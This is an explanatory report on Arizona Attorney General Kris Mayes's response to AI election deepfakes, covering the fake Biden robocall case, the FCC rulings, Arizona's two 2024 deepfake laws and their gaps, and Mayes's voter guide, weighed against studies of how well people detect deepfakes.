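# Kris Mayes on AI election deepfakes and robocalls in Arizona, 2024 to 2026

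## The fake Biden robocall and Mayes's first response, January and February 2024

Kris Mayes, a Democrat, is the Attorney General of Arizona, the state's chief law enforcement officer. Her office also takes complaints from consumers who believe someone has defrauded them. Her short record on election deception made with artificial intelligence (AI) begins in January and February 2024, around the time robocalls played a fake recording of President Joe Biden to people in New Hampshire. It continues through that year, when Arizona passed two laws on deepfakes and Mayes published a guide for voters.

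A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A voice clone is AI-made speech that imitates a particular person's voice. The software works from a recording of that person and can read out any text the user supplies. A robocall is a phone call that plays a recorded or artificial voice, usually sent to many numbers automatically. Spoofing means falsifying the caller ID so that a call seems to come from someone else. The New Hampshire call was a robocall that used a deepfake voice clone and a spoofed number, and the largest penalty in the case was for the spoofing.

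### The call

New Hampshire held its presidential primary on Tuesday, January 23, 2024, defying the Democratic National Committee, which had taken away the state's traditional place in the calendar. Biden did not put his name on the ballot, and supporters campaigned to write it in. On the Sunday evening before the vote, Democrats around the state got phone calls in which a voice that sounded like the president's dismissed a Republican effort to draw them into the primary as "a bunch of malarkey". The voice told them, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," and then, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." This was false, because people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election.

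Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, was behind the robocall. He had done work for Dean Phillips, a Democrat challenging Biden for the nomination, but the Phillips campaign denied any involvement and Kramer said it had known nothing. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the federal agency that regulates telephone service, reconstructs the operation almost hour by hour from subpoenaed emails and an interview with Kramer. On Friday, January 19, Kramer asked the company Voice Broadcasting for a Sunday-night robocall to perhaps 25,000 numbers. On Saturday morning he emailed a script, which included the word "malarkey", to an acquaintance who knew the technology, a New Orleans street magician whom the Granite Post names as Carpenter. The magician ran the script through the website of ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice-generating software,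 and sent back two versions. This took a little over an hour, according to the email timestamps, and Kramer's father paid the magician $150 for it.

Kramer also needed a phone number to display. He looked through federal campaign finance filings for the group behind the write-in campaign and picked the number of its treasurer, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. She was Kathy Sullivan, according to the League of Women Voters' case summary. Kramer told investigators that people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer calls from within the state. The message ended by telling listeners to call the same number to stop further calls, so their calls went to Sullivan. She received the first at about 6:17 p.m. and ten more by 8 p.m., while she was out at dinner. She reported them to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

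Voice Broadcasting took Kramer's order for the calls and his list of likely Democratic voters. It placed the calls using the equipment of Life Corporation, a Texas firm under the same ownership. Life passed them to carriers including Lingo Telecom, which put many of them onto the public telephone network. American carriers attach a digital rating to calls to show how confident they are that the caller has a right to the number shown. According to the FCC (2024) in the news release proposing a fine against Lingo, the company gave these calls the highest rating, which made the spoofing harder for other carriers to detect.

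Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 p.m. That figure is more reliable than the early estimate of 5,000 to 25,000 by Nomorobo, a call-monitoring service, but it does not show how many people the calls persuaded.

### The task force's letter

The Industry Traceback Group, a telephone industry consortium, traced the calls back from carrier to carrier to find their source. On February 6, New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, announced in his office's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) that the calls came from Life Corporation and an individual named Walter Monk. His office ordered the company to stop violating the state's law against voter suppression. The FCC sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter the same day. The Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force, a bipartisan group of 51 attorneys general, also sent Life Corporation a warning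 letter. Mayes is a member of the group, and this letter was her first response to the case.

When the attorneys general wrote to a company whose equipment had carried the calls, Kramer had not yet been publicly identified as the person who planned them. His name came out on February 23, when the magician told NBC News that Kramer had hired him, and Kramer took responsibility three days later.

The letter told Life Corporation and its executives to stop any illegal call traffic immediately, and warned that they might otherwise be violating two federal statutes and state consumer protection laws. The first, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), forbids calls to a home that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand or an exemption applies. It has similar rules for mobile phones. Someone who receives an illegal call can sue for $500,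 and a court may triple that if the caller acted knowingly. The second, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, forbids knowingly sending false caller ID information, but only if the sender intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

Neither is an election law. New Hampshire could invoke its own voter suppression statute, but the other attorneys general had no comparable authority over calls made to another state's voters, so they relied on the telephone and consumer rules they routinely enforce. The letter imposed nothing, but it put Life on notice, which would make it harder for the company to plead ignorance if similar calls appeared again.

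Mayes's office announced the letter in a press release, *Attorney General Mayes Issues Bipartisan Warning to Suspected Election Scam AI Robocallers*. "Using AI to impersonate the President and lie to voters is beyond unacceptable," she said in the release. She said such practices "have no place in our democracy" and would "only further erode public trust in our electoral process". She was "proud to stand with my fellow attorneys general in pushing back against this fraud".

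Mayes's release is undated, but it came out on Tuesday, February 6, 2024, or in the few days after. Her office wrote that the letter had gone out "this week" and that New Hampshire had issued its order to Life Corporation "today". New Hampshire issued that order on February 6, and the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel and Bipartisan National Task Force Issues Warning* (2024), which announces the same letter, has the same date.

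North Carolina's attorney general, Josh Stein, led the effort, and a member of his staff wrote to the company on the task force's behalf. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Issues Bipartisan Warning* matches the Arizona release nearly word for word, including the phrase "the other 50 bipartisan attorneys general", except that it names Stein instead of Mayes and has a different quotation. The legal claims and the threat were joint work. Mayes individually contributed her name and three sentences of condemnation, in which she proposed no new law and claimed no new power for her office.

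### The FCC letter and the FCC's ruling

Mayes had taken a position on AI voices in telemarketing before the fake Biden call. In November 2023, the FCC asked for public comment on how the TCPA applied to AI, including whether an AI able to hold a conversation might count as the equivalent of a live agent. This mattered to telemarketers because the rules on artificial voices don't cover calls from live people. On January 16, 2024, five days before the robocall, 26 attorneys general replied. Pennsylvania's attorney general sent the letter, and Mayes signed it along with Democrats and Republicans from states as politically different as California and Mississippi.

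The State Attorneys General (2024) argued that even considering whether to treat AI calls as live conversations might give unscrupulous businesses a "stamp of approval" to flood people with calls they had never agreed to. They compared AI to "soundboard" technology, which lets a human agent on the line pick recorded phrases to play. The FCC had refused to treat soundboard calls as live conversations, and the attorneys general wanted the same decision for AI. They said any technology that generates a human voice should count as an artificial voice under the TCPA, and anyone subject to the statute who uses it to call consumers should follow the consent rules.

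Mayes added her own statement in the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Urges FCC to Regulate Usage of Artificial Intelligence*. "With technology constantly evolving, our regulations must evolve alongside to protect consumers," she said. She said businesses should not use AI to "blur the lines between human and automated interactions in marketing calls", and any AI that mimics conversation should "adhere to the same regulations that govern traditional marketing calls". Her office wrote that she had joined the letter "last week", which would put the release in the week of the New Hampshire primary, but the release is entirely about telemarketing and does not mention elections. Her concern was consumer protection, as it was in the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Warns of the Danger of Artificial Intelligence Voice-Clone Scams*, where she warned families about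 callers who imitate a relative in distress and ask for money.

The FCC responded on February 8, two days after the task force's letter. Its *Declaratory Ruling* (2024) confirmed that "artificial or prerecorded voice" in the TCPA covers AI-generated voices, including voice clones, because no person is speaking. Unless an exemption applies, callers who use these voices need the recipient's prior consent, which must be in writing for telemarketing calls. The message must also identify at the start who is responsible for it. The FCC ruled out any exception for technology claimed to be as good as a live agent, the point the attorneys general had pressed.

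Two of the commissioners credited the attorneys general and mentioned that there were 26 of them. Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC, added that under the ruling state attorneys general "can go after the bad actors behind these robocalls" and seek damages. The ruling helped Mayes in practice because it settled that a federal law she could already enforce covered AI voices, before Arizona had passed its own deepfake laws. But the FCC had needed little persuading from the letter. It had said in November that it thought the law covered voice cloning, telephone industry groups asked for the same clarification, and no commenter opposed it.

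The ruling was also narrower than much of the publicity suggested. As the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), the FCC had only placed AI voices in robocalls under the restrictions that govern other artificial and recorded voices, although headlines announced that they were now illegal. A campaign may still use an AI voice if it has the voter's consent. The TCPA already applied to the Biden call before the ruling, because the call played a recording and the law had covered recordings since 1991.

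### What became of the case

Mayes brought none of the proceedings that followed. They belonged to the FCC, to New Hampshire prosecutors and to private plaintiffs.

Lingo settled first, agreeing in August 2024 to pay $1 million (WBUR, 2024) and to check its customers more strictly. The FCC had sought $2 million because the company gave the caller ID a false grade of confidence. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act. It verified 3,000 of the spoofed calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because of the gravity of the conduct. *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (Inside Global Tech, 2024) notes that the FCC accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of breaking the TCPA. The FCC used the cloned voice as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive, but it fined him for displaying someone else's phone number, so this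 fine would have had no basis if he had shown a number of his own.

On June 13, 2025, a jury in Belknap County, New Hampshire, acquitted Kramer of all 22 state charges, 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He never denied arranging the calls. He testified that he had meant them as a warning about AI, and he argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary, held against the national party's wishes, was only a straw poll. Juries do not give reasons for their verdicts, so it is unclear whether either argument persuaded this one.

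The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters who had received the call filed a civil suit against Kramer, Lingo, Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation in March 2024. None of the three voters had believed the call, and all of them had voted. The plaintiffs dropped their claims against Lingo by agreement. In May 2025 the court approved a settlement in which Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation, the company the task force had warned, agreed to adopt safeguards against such calls. Kramer never appeared in the case. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge found him liable under the Voting Rights Act, the TCPA and two state election laws. His acquittal did not prevent this, because a civil plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. She recommended $7,500 for each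 voter, which is the sum of $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under the state laws, tripled because he had acted knowingly.

She also recommended an injunction, a court order that would bar Kramer, anywhere in the United States, from using automated dialing for election calls in which a manipulated recording makes someone appear to say something they did not, unless that person has consented. The district judge adopted the recommendations on November 21, 2025. The Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* quotes a lawyer for the League calling the outcome a "critical precedent against the weaponization of artificial intelligence in elections". The precedent is weak because Kramer did not answer the suit, so the court took the plaintiffs' allegations as true and nobody contested the facts or the law at this stage. The magistrate judge also expressly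 assumed, without deciding, that private parties may sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act.

Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the voters, and he has also refused to pay the FCC. The FCC cannot force him to pay. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that an FCC fine is not by itself a binding judgment, as Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains. If Kramer keeps refusing, the Justice Department would have to sue him in federal court and prove the case anew.

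## Arizona's two deepfake laws of May 2024

In the months after the New Hampshire robocall, the Arizona legislature considered several bills on deepfakes, and two of them became law in May 2024. The digital impersonation law, House Bill 2394, lets a person imitated by a deepfake ask a court to declare it fake. The deepfake disclosure law, Senate Bill 1359, requires an AI label on certain deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election.

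Mayes does not appear to have commented publicly on either bill. The closest she came was in a later press release from her office, *Attorney General Mayes Joins Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment*, about her joining 39 other attorneys general in opposing a proposed ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws. Her office listed "election interference" among the dangers of AI but mentioned neither Arizona law, and Mayes's own quotation is about jobs, water, fraud and exploitation.

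### Drafting and passing the digital impersonation law

Alexander Kolodin, a Republican state representative from Scottsdale, sponsored the digital impersonation bill. In KJZZ's *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI* (2024), he recalled that the host of a podcast he knew well had revealed that an artificial voice told the last story, which Kolodin had not noticed. He also cited a crude fake video of President Biden announcing a military draft, which some people online had believed.

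When he got stuck on how to define a deepfake, he asked ChatGPT, according to PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Used to Write Part of Arizona State Law on Deepfakes* (2024). "I am by no means a computer scientist," he said. He told KJZZ that several lawyers had reviewed the wording. A spokesperson for Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, said Hobbs had not known about the AI drafting when she signed the bill.

The definition covers media in which someone has used "deep generative methods and artificial intelligence techniques" to simulate a person's likeness or voice. Kolodin's original bill, *HB 2394*, already contained this phrase, and legislators did not change it. Because the definition depends on the method used, the law would not cover a human mimic or an editor who spliced together genuine recordings, even if they fooled many people.

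The bill was already before the House on the day New Hampshire voted, and a committee approved it the next day, January 24, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2394* (2024). The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2394* lists floor votes of 55–0 in the House, 29–0 in the Senate and 57–0 when the House approved the final version. Hobbs signed it on May 21, 2024.

### What a plaintiff must prove

The law is now in the state code as the Arizona State Legislature's *16-1023. Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions*. Any citizen of Arizona may sue over a deepfake of themselves, and so may any candidate for public or party office who will appear on an Arizona ballot. This includes candidates for president, who need not live in the state. The plaintiff has two years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, that someone had published the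 deepfake.

The plaintiff must prove that someone published the deepfake to at least one other person without the plaintiff's consent. The maker must have intended to deceive people or lead them to think the deepfake was authentic, and it must be convincing enough that a reasonable person would take it for something the plaintiff really said or did. Commentary, parody, satire, criticism and artistic expression do not count as digital impersonation. Because the definition contains these exclusions, the plaintiff must show that the deepfake is none of them.

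The plaintiff must also prove either that the publisher failed to convey that the recording was fake or disputed, or that this would not have been obvious to a reasonable person. KJZZ reported that a deepfake with a disclosure remains lawful. That will usually be true, but because the plaintiff needs to prove only one of these points, they could argue that a disclosure is not enough if it is so small or so late that most people would miss it.

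Online platforms are not liable for what their users post. If the deepfake appears in a paid advertisement, the plaintiff may sue only whoever originated, ordered, placed or paid for it, so a television station that ran the advertisement for a customer cannot be sued.

A plaintiff who cannot wait for a trial may ask the superior court for preliminary declaratory relief. Declaratory relief is a court's formal statement of the facts or rights in a dispute, without an order to pay or to take anything down. The judge must rule within two days of receiving the papers, excluding weekends and court holidays. The publisher has a right to appear and present evidence. The judge may rule without the publisher only if the plaintiff has sworn to the complaint and explained why reasonable efforts to serve the publisher failed.

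To get this quick ruling, the plaintiff must also show a reason for urgency. A candidate can do this by showing that the election for the office is no more than 180 days away. A plaintiff can instead show that the deepfake depicts them naked, in a sexual act or committing a crime, or that without a ruling they would probably suffer significant hardship or irreparable damage to their reputation. A candidate can therefore sue more than 180 days before the election, but must then use one of these other grounds or wait for a permanent declaration.

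Kolodin's original bill required a "preponderance of the evidence" for the quick ruling, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. The final law requires "clear and convincing evidence", meaning the claim is highly probable or reasonably certain. The candidate therefore has to meet the higher standard in the first two days, when there has been the least time to gather evidence. A permanent declaration still takes only a preponderance, but the trial may come after the election. In a contested case, either side may have a jury decide on the permanent declaration.

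Kolodin accepted this difficulty. He told KAWC (2024), a public radio station, that a presidential campaign might have technical staff who could produce the proof immediately, but others might be unable to. "We've made it not so easy to do," he said, explaining that the main concern was to protect the First Amendment.

### Why a candidate normally gets only a declaration

The law's text rules out injunctive relief, such as an order to remove a video, for almost every candidate, although the bill's title mentioned such relief and KJZZ reported that candidates have a right to it. A court may order removal or award damages only if the deepfake shows the plaintiff naked or in a sexual act, appeals to prurient interests and offends local community standards. The plaintiff must also not have been a public figure when the claim arose. The publisher must have known that the material was fake when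 publishing it, or have failed to take reasonable corrective action within 21 days of finding out.

American courts generally treat candidates as public figures, so even a candidate in a pornographic deepfake would normally get only a declaration. A candidate shown taking a bribe would be ineligible for further relief both as a public figure and because the deepfake isn't sexual. The most likely exception is a sexual deepfake published before the person entered public life.

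Kolodin designed the law this way from the start. He described himself as a "First Amendment absolutist" in Arizona Sonora News' *Arizona looks to regulate AI and deep fakes in elections*. He said that deleting a deepfake would do little for a public figure because copies would survive online, but that a candidate would at least have "a piece of paper from a court". He also told KAWC that he did not want judges with only two days to decide a case to be able to order material off the internet.

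Paul Coble, a lawyer who heads the AI department at Rose Law Group, argued in *Arizona's new deepfake law is well-Intentioned, but fatally flawed* (2024) that winning a ruling under the law is of very little use. He pointed out that the publisher can go on distributing the deepfake after losing, and that no one can rely on the judge's preliminary findings later in the case or in another one. He also noted that the law gives a judge two days to rule but lets the publisher of a sexual deepfake leave it up for almost three weeks without owing damages.

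The bar on using the judge's findings applies only to the preliminary stage, so a permanent declaration should bind the parties like any other judgment. Coble therefore went too far in concluding that public figures can get no binding ruling. But a candidate is likely to get only the preliminary ruling before the vote, and its value depends on whether journalists report it and platforms choose to act on it.

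### The deepfake disclosure law

At the committee hearing on Kolodin's bill, Laura Terech, a Democratic representative, praised it but suggested borrowing from Wisconsin and Michigan, which were requiring labels on AI-made election material. Senator Frank Carroll, a Republican, sponsored a separate bill with a similar requirement for deepfakes of candidates. Fischer's *Arizona lawmakers want truth in advertising* reported that Carroll told a House committee he could make a deepfake that turned its chairman into "the most evil person in the world".

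The Senate passed Carroll's bill 24–4 on February 29, 2024, and the House passed an amended version 56–0 on May 1 (Arizona State Senate fact sheet, 2024). The Senate approved the final version on May 22, and Hobbs signed it on May 29 (Plural Policy, *SB 1359*, 2024). The law is now section 16-1024 of Arizona's statutes (Arizona State Legislature, *16-1024. Deepfakes; candidates; exemptions; civil liability; definitions*).

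In the 90 days before an election in which a candidate is on the ballot, a person who uses AI or other digital technology to generate a "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake" of the candidate may not distribute it without a clear and conspicuous disclosure. The disclosure must convey to a reasonable person that the media includes AI-generated content, but the law does not require any particular wording, size or position. Fischer gave the period as 60 days at the start of his report and 90 further down; 90 is correct.

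A deepfake is "deceptive and fraudulent" only if its creator knows that it is false, intends to injure the candidate's reputation, and designed it to make a reasonable person think that someone said or did something they did not. A flattering fake is therefore lawful without a label, even if it deceives viewers. For example, a campaign could publish a fake video of its own candidate comforting flood victims. Satire, parody, online platforms and the companies that supply the technology are exempt.

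The legislature's description is broader than the law. *Municipal Oversight & Elections*, the Arizona State Legislature's summary of the year's election bills, describes a ban on "creating, sponsoring or distributing" such a deepfake, but the law forbids a creator to "create and distribute" one. The law does not cover someone who only shares a stranger's deepfake, even if they know it is fake and want to hurt the candidate.

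The version that the Senate first passed was much tougher, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1359*. A violation was a class 1 misdemeanor, the most serious kind in Arizona. It became a felony if the offender had been convicted of the same offense in the previous five years or intended to cause violence or bodily harm. The bill protected political parties as well as candidates. It also let the candidate ask a court to stop publication, a power that neither Kolodin's bill nor the final version of Carroll's bill provides.

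The House removed the criminal offences to win support for the bill, according to Fischer. It also removed rules for audio that would have required a spoken disclosure at the beginning and end of a recording, and every two minutes in a long one. Those rules would have given regulators a simple way to check whether a robocall complied. The House also removed exemptions for broadcasters and news publications, but the law covers only creators, so a newsroom that merely reports on someone else's deepfake faces little legal risk.

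### The penalty and the effective dates

The House replaced the criminal offences with a civil penalty, a fine imposed without a criminal conviction. It took the rates from the Arizona State Legislature's *16-937. Failure to file; penalties; notice; suspension*, which penalizes political committees for filing campaign finance reports late. The creator owes $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that.

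For someone who distributes an unlabelled deepfake on every one of the 90 days, the sum is:

- 15 days × $10 = $150
- 75 days × $25 = $1,875
- Total = $2,025

The penalty depends on the number of days, not the size of the audience. A video that a million people watch on the day before an election costs its creator $10. A campaign with any budget could treat this as a minor expense, so the law's effect depends largely on whether creators mind being seen to break it.

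The two laws took effect almost four months apart. Kolodin's bill was an emergency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber and takes effect on signature. It was signed on May 21, but a clause delayed its application by 14 days, to June 4, so candidates could use it for the last eight weeks before the state primary on July 30. Carroll's bill had no emergency clause and took effect on September 14, 2024, with most of that year's legislation. By then the primary was over and only 52 of the 90 days before the general election on November 5 were left, so the maximum penalty that year was $1,075.

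### A fake call telling Arizonans not to vote

Neither law would do much against a repeat of the New Hampshire robocall in Arizona, in which a voice clone of a candidate on the ballot calls thousands of the candidate's supporters on the Sunday evening before a Tuesday election and tells them to stay at home.

The candidate could sue under the digital impersonation law, which covers simulated voices. Only the person the deepfake imitates has a claim, so the voters who received the call could not sue, and neither could someone in the position of Kathy Sullivan, whose phone number Kramer displayed. If the candidate filed on Monday, the judge would have until Wednesday, the day after the election, to rule. A judge might well move faster, but the New Hampshire calls were over within about an hour, and a candidate can issue a public denial sooner than any court can issue a declaration.

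The disclosure law fits the call badly because it requires intent to harm the candidate's reputation. The caller would know that the recording was false and would mean to mislead people, but the purpose would be to keep voters at home. A prosecutor or regulator could plausibly argue that the call also has the effect of harming the candidate's reputation, by making them appear to mislead their own supporters. But the legal test is the creator's intent, and a caller could want to lower turnout without caring what anyone thought of the candidate.

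The disclosure law has other gaps. It covers a creator who also distributes, but Kramer wrote the script and arranged the calls, while the magician generated the voice. A court might treat Kramer as the creator because he commissioned the recording, but the text is unclear on this. The law also protects only candidates whose names are on the ballot, and Biden was a write-in candidate in New Hampshire. If the law did apply, the penalty for one evening of calls would be $10, less than the $150 Kramer's father paid for the recording.

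Older Arizona laws are a better match. *16-1013. Coercion or intimidation of elector; classification* makes it a misdemeanor to use a "fraudulent device or contrivance" to get a voter not to vote. *16-1006. Changing vote of elector by corrupt means or inducement; classification* makes it a felony to try to deter someone from voting by "any corrupt means". Neither offence requires AI or harm to a candidate's reputation, but a prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that a fake voice is the kind of fraud or corruption the legislature meant.

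Arizona later added a crime aimed at AI impersonation. Senator John Kavanagh had sponsored such a bill in 2024, but it died when the session ended, according to Ventura's *The Current State of Deepfake Laws in Arizona*. Hobbs had vetoed a similar bill because she thought it duplicated Kavanagh's. Kavanagh succeeded in 2025, and the Arizona State Legislature's *13-2006. Criminal impersonation; classification* now makes it a felony to use a computer-generated voice, image or video of another person with intent to defraud. Under the law, defrauding means deceiving someone "to gain a benefit", and it is unclear whether a lower turnout for an opponent would count as a benefit.

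### The Kari Lake video

In March 2024, before either bill had become law, the Arizona Agenda newsletter published a deepfake of Kari Lake, a Republican running for the U.S. Senate, to show readers how easy it was to make one. Its article *Kari Lake does us a solid* introduced the video as a testimonial that Lake had offered to film. A software engineer had spent an hour or two making it and others like it by combining face-swapping, a voice clone and lip-syncing. Hank Stephenson, the newsletter's co-founder, told the Washington Post that he had expected the result to be too poor to trick anyone and "was blown away" (reprinted by Stars and Stripes, 2024).

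The deepfake of Kari Lake urges viewers to subscribe and warns them about AI in the coming election, "like this video, which is an AI deepfake the Arizona Agenda made", according to The Hill's *Arizona newsletter makes Kari Lake deepfake*. On March 22, Lake's lawyer sent a letter demanding the "immediate removal" of the videos, MEAWW reported, citing the Daily Mail.

The disclosure law would not have applied to the video even if it had been in force, because the primary was still 130 days away. An identical video released in June would have fallen within the law's 90-day window, but its script contains the required disclosure. The newsletter also had a good argument that it meant to warn voters and not to injure Lake's reputation.

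The digital impersonation law comes a little closer to covering the video. The primary was within 180 days, so Lake could have asked for a quick ruling. She could also have pointed out that the newsletter presented the video as real and that most people who saw it needed a moment to realize it was fake. But the test is whether a reasonable viewer would believe that Lake had said these things, and a viewer who heard the whole message would know that she had not. The newsletter could also have defended the video as commentary or satire. Even if Lake had won, she would have received a declaration that the video was a deepfake, which the video already disclosed. Under either law, she could not have obtained the removal her lawyer demanded.

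The outcome might be different for someone who cut out the admission and posted the rest. The Arizona Agenda observed that the fake was harder to spot in a five-second clip. Lake could sue the person who posted such a clip under the digital impersonation law, but she would have to show that someone had created it to deceive, and the original video was made for the opposite purpose. The disclosure law would apply only if a court decided both that trimming a video counts as generating a new deepfake and that the person who trimmed it meant to damage her reputation.

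## Warnings to voters and the power to enforce, summer to November 2024

Both of Arizona's deepfake laws were in force by mid-September 2024, and early voting began on October 9. Mayes spent the last weeks of the campaign warning voters about AI. Her office's election web page, *Election 2024* (2024), had a paragraph on the subject and linked to the office's short guide, *Protecting Arizona Voters From AI-Generated Election Misinformation* (2024), which is her fullest public statement on election deepfakes.

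Officials in other states were publishing much the same advice. Pluribus News' *Officials issue warnings about AI-generated deepfakes ahead of Election Day* (2024) names ten states, including Arizona, where senior officials from both parties were trying to educate voters. Illinois had released its guide in September, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Issues Free Guide to Protect Voters* (2024). New York's attorney general had also issued a guide, with the same title as Arizona's except for the state's name, according to Newsday. The advice is therefore fairly standard, and only the opening letter is in Mayes's own name.

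### What the guide told voters

In the letter, Mayes wrote that AI makes it "easy to accidentally find misleading and incorrect information about our elections online". She recommended using county election offices and the Secretary of State's website for general information and to check claims found elsewhere.

The guide lists "clues" that a video or recording may be a deepfake: "unnatural appearance or body movements", "unusual lighting", "shadows", or "irregular audio". It says deepfakes "can be difficult to spot" but does not explain what makes a shadow suspicious. It also suggests checking the official accounts of government officials or trusted news organizations, and seeing whether several sources have the same information.

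Mayes's office asked people to double-check election information before sharing it and not to share anything they suspected was fake. It advised particular caution with emotional, sensational or surprising posts. It warned that a "verified" badge does not make an account trustworthy and that accounts with large followings may spread false information by mistake.

The guide also covers voters who are misinformed without anyone trying to deceive them. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote might "end up at the wrong polling site" or get the wrong deadline, and some search engines put AI-generated summaries above their results. The office made an exception for AZ BallotBot, the Secretary of State's own chatbot. The general warning was reasonable, since a 2024 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, found that many chatbots frequently gave inaccurate answers about voting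 with a disability, according to StateScoop's *Arizona secretary of state expands AI chatbot ahead of midterm elections*.

The guide ends with two sentences on the law and how to report a deepfake. The office wrote that "Arizona law restricts the use of deepfake images of election candidates" and that creators "may be subject to civil penalties". This refers to the deepfake disclosure law, but the office did not name it or mention the 90-day period or the label. It told voters they could report an election-related deepfake "video or image" to the Secretary of State and linked to that office's general contact page. It did not invite reports to Mayes or mention audio, although the disclosure law covers audio and the fake Biden robocall was audio.

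### Whether people can see or hear the clues

Advice to look for visual flaws was common in 2024. Lucas Hanson of CivAI, a nonprofit that tracks AI in politics, told ABC News that fake images often had the wrong number of fingers "at least for now" (Dwyer and Herndon, 2024, *AI deepfakes a top concern for election officials with voting underway*). Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this kind of advice still helps somewhat with older types of deepfake but much less with newer ones.

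Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested whether people could tell fake from genuine five-second videos of a single person speaking, in settings such as press briefings and studio interviews. The fakes came from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Participants recognized 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the genuine videos. They recognized 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections made largely with older methods, such as face-swapping and lip-syncing.

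Participants could partly tell fake videos from genuine ones, although the researchers call the 52.6% near chance. They labelled 24% of the genuine videos fake and more than twice that share of the fakes, but still missed almost half of the fakes. The clips were short and silent, so nobody could use the guide's clue about irregular audio. A longer video with sound would give viewers more clues.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fake recordings, almost the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but their accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Fakes made with commercial voice generators, the kind Kramer's magician used, were the hardest to catch, and players identified 61.3% of them.

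Half the clips in the game were fake, but most recordings a voter hears are genuine. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 political recordings are fake. A listener as accurate as these players would catch about 7 of the 10, but would also call about 355 of the 990 genuine ones fake. Only about 2% of the recordings the listener called fake would actually be fake.

Müller and Choong recommend that awareness campaigns also address excessive suspicion, which Mayes's guide does not do. Their study does not show that such campaigns cause this suspicion. The players were volunteers, and some of the genuine recordings in the later game came from collections that did not exist in 2021, so the choice of clips may explain part of the decline.

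People do even worse when they have to recognize a particular speaker, as voters must when a caller claims to be a candidate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which participants mistook a voice clone for the real person 80% of the time.

Training can help people detect fakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which people who learned about the typical flaws of fake faces detected them better than untrained people, though the faces came from StyleGAN, an older generator. In the listening game, accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15, but these players learned the right answer after every clip, unlike a voter who only reads three bullet points.

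The guide's advice on checking sources has remained more useful, because it doesn't depend on how realistic the fake is. A voter who hears that the election has moved to Wednesday can look up the date without deciding whether the voice is real. Checking sources works less well for a private remark attributed to a candidate, which no official website can confirm or rule out.

### Fontes's deepfake and training exercises

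Adrian Fontes, a Democrat and, as Secretary of State, Arizona's chief election officer, had started preparing for AI before the New Hampshire robocall. In December 2023 his office brought together more than 150 election workers for two days of tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis, according to Scripps News' *Arizona's secretary of state trains election officials on threats from AI deepfakes*. The Brennan Center for Justice, the Elections Group and the Institute for the Future helped create the exercises.

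The organizers interrupted participants with problems to solve. Dwyer and Herndon reported that one was an AI-generated headline on Election Day claiming that there had been shootings at polling places and that officials had moved the vote to November 6. In a version for journalists, participants had to deal with a rumor about a ballot drop box at a strip club and a chatbot giving out wrong information. Fontes told Scripps News that the aim was to train people "to make decisions under pressure".

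Fontes also had a deepfake made of himself. The version shown to journalists had him seated behind a desk under a large label reading "AI-generated for educational purposes only". He presented another clip on NBC's *Meet the Press* on May 26, 2024, which opened with an announcement that it was an AI version of him. Graziosi (2024), in *Arizona official uses deepfake version of himself to warn voters*, found the speech stilted and some facial movements odd, but the video otherwise fairly convincing. Fontes said on the program that AI was "not a new weapon" but an amplifier of false information.

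By September, Fontes's office had organized six exercises around the state, plus separate ones for police and the media. Fontes (2024), in *Statement of Adrian Fontes*, told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives that a deepfake of him in one exercise was "near impossible to discern" from the real Fontes until it spoke French and Chinese, which he does not speak. Most voters, unlike people who knew him, could not have used that clue to spot the fake.

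He also set up an advisory committee on AI and election security, with members from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities. The Arizona Secretary of State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) & Election Security Advisory Committee* (2025) lists the committee's recommendations, including year-round voter education and plans for responding to incidents. Arizona State University later built on the committee's work with training camps for election officials from more than 20 states, according to the federal Election Assistance Commission's award listing, *Honorable Mention for Innovations or New Practices in Election Administration* (2025).

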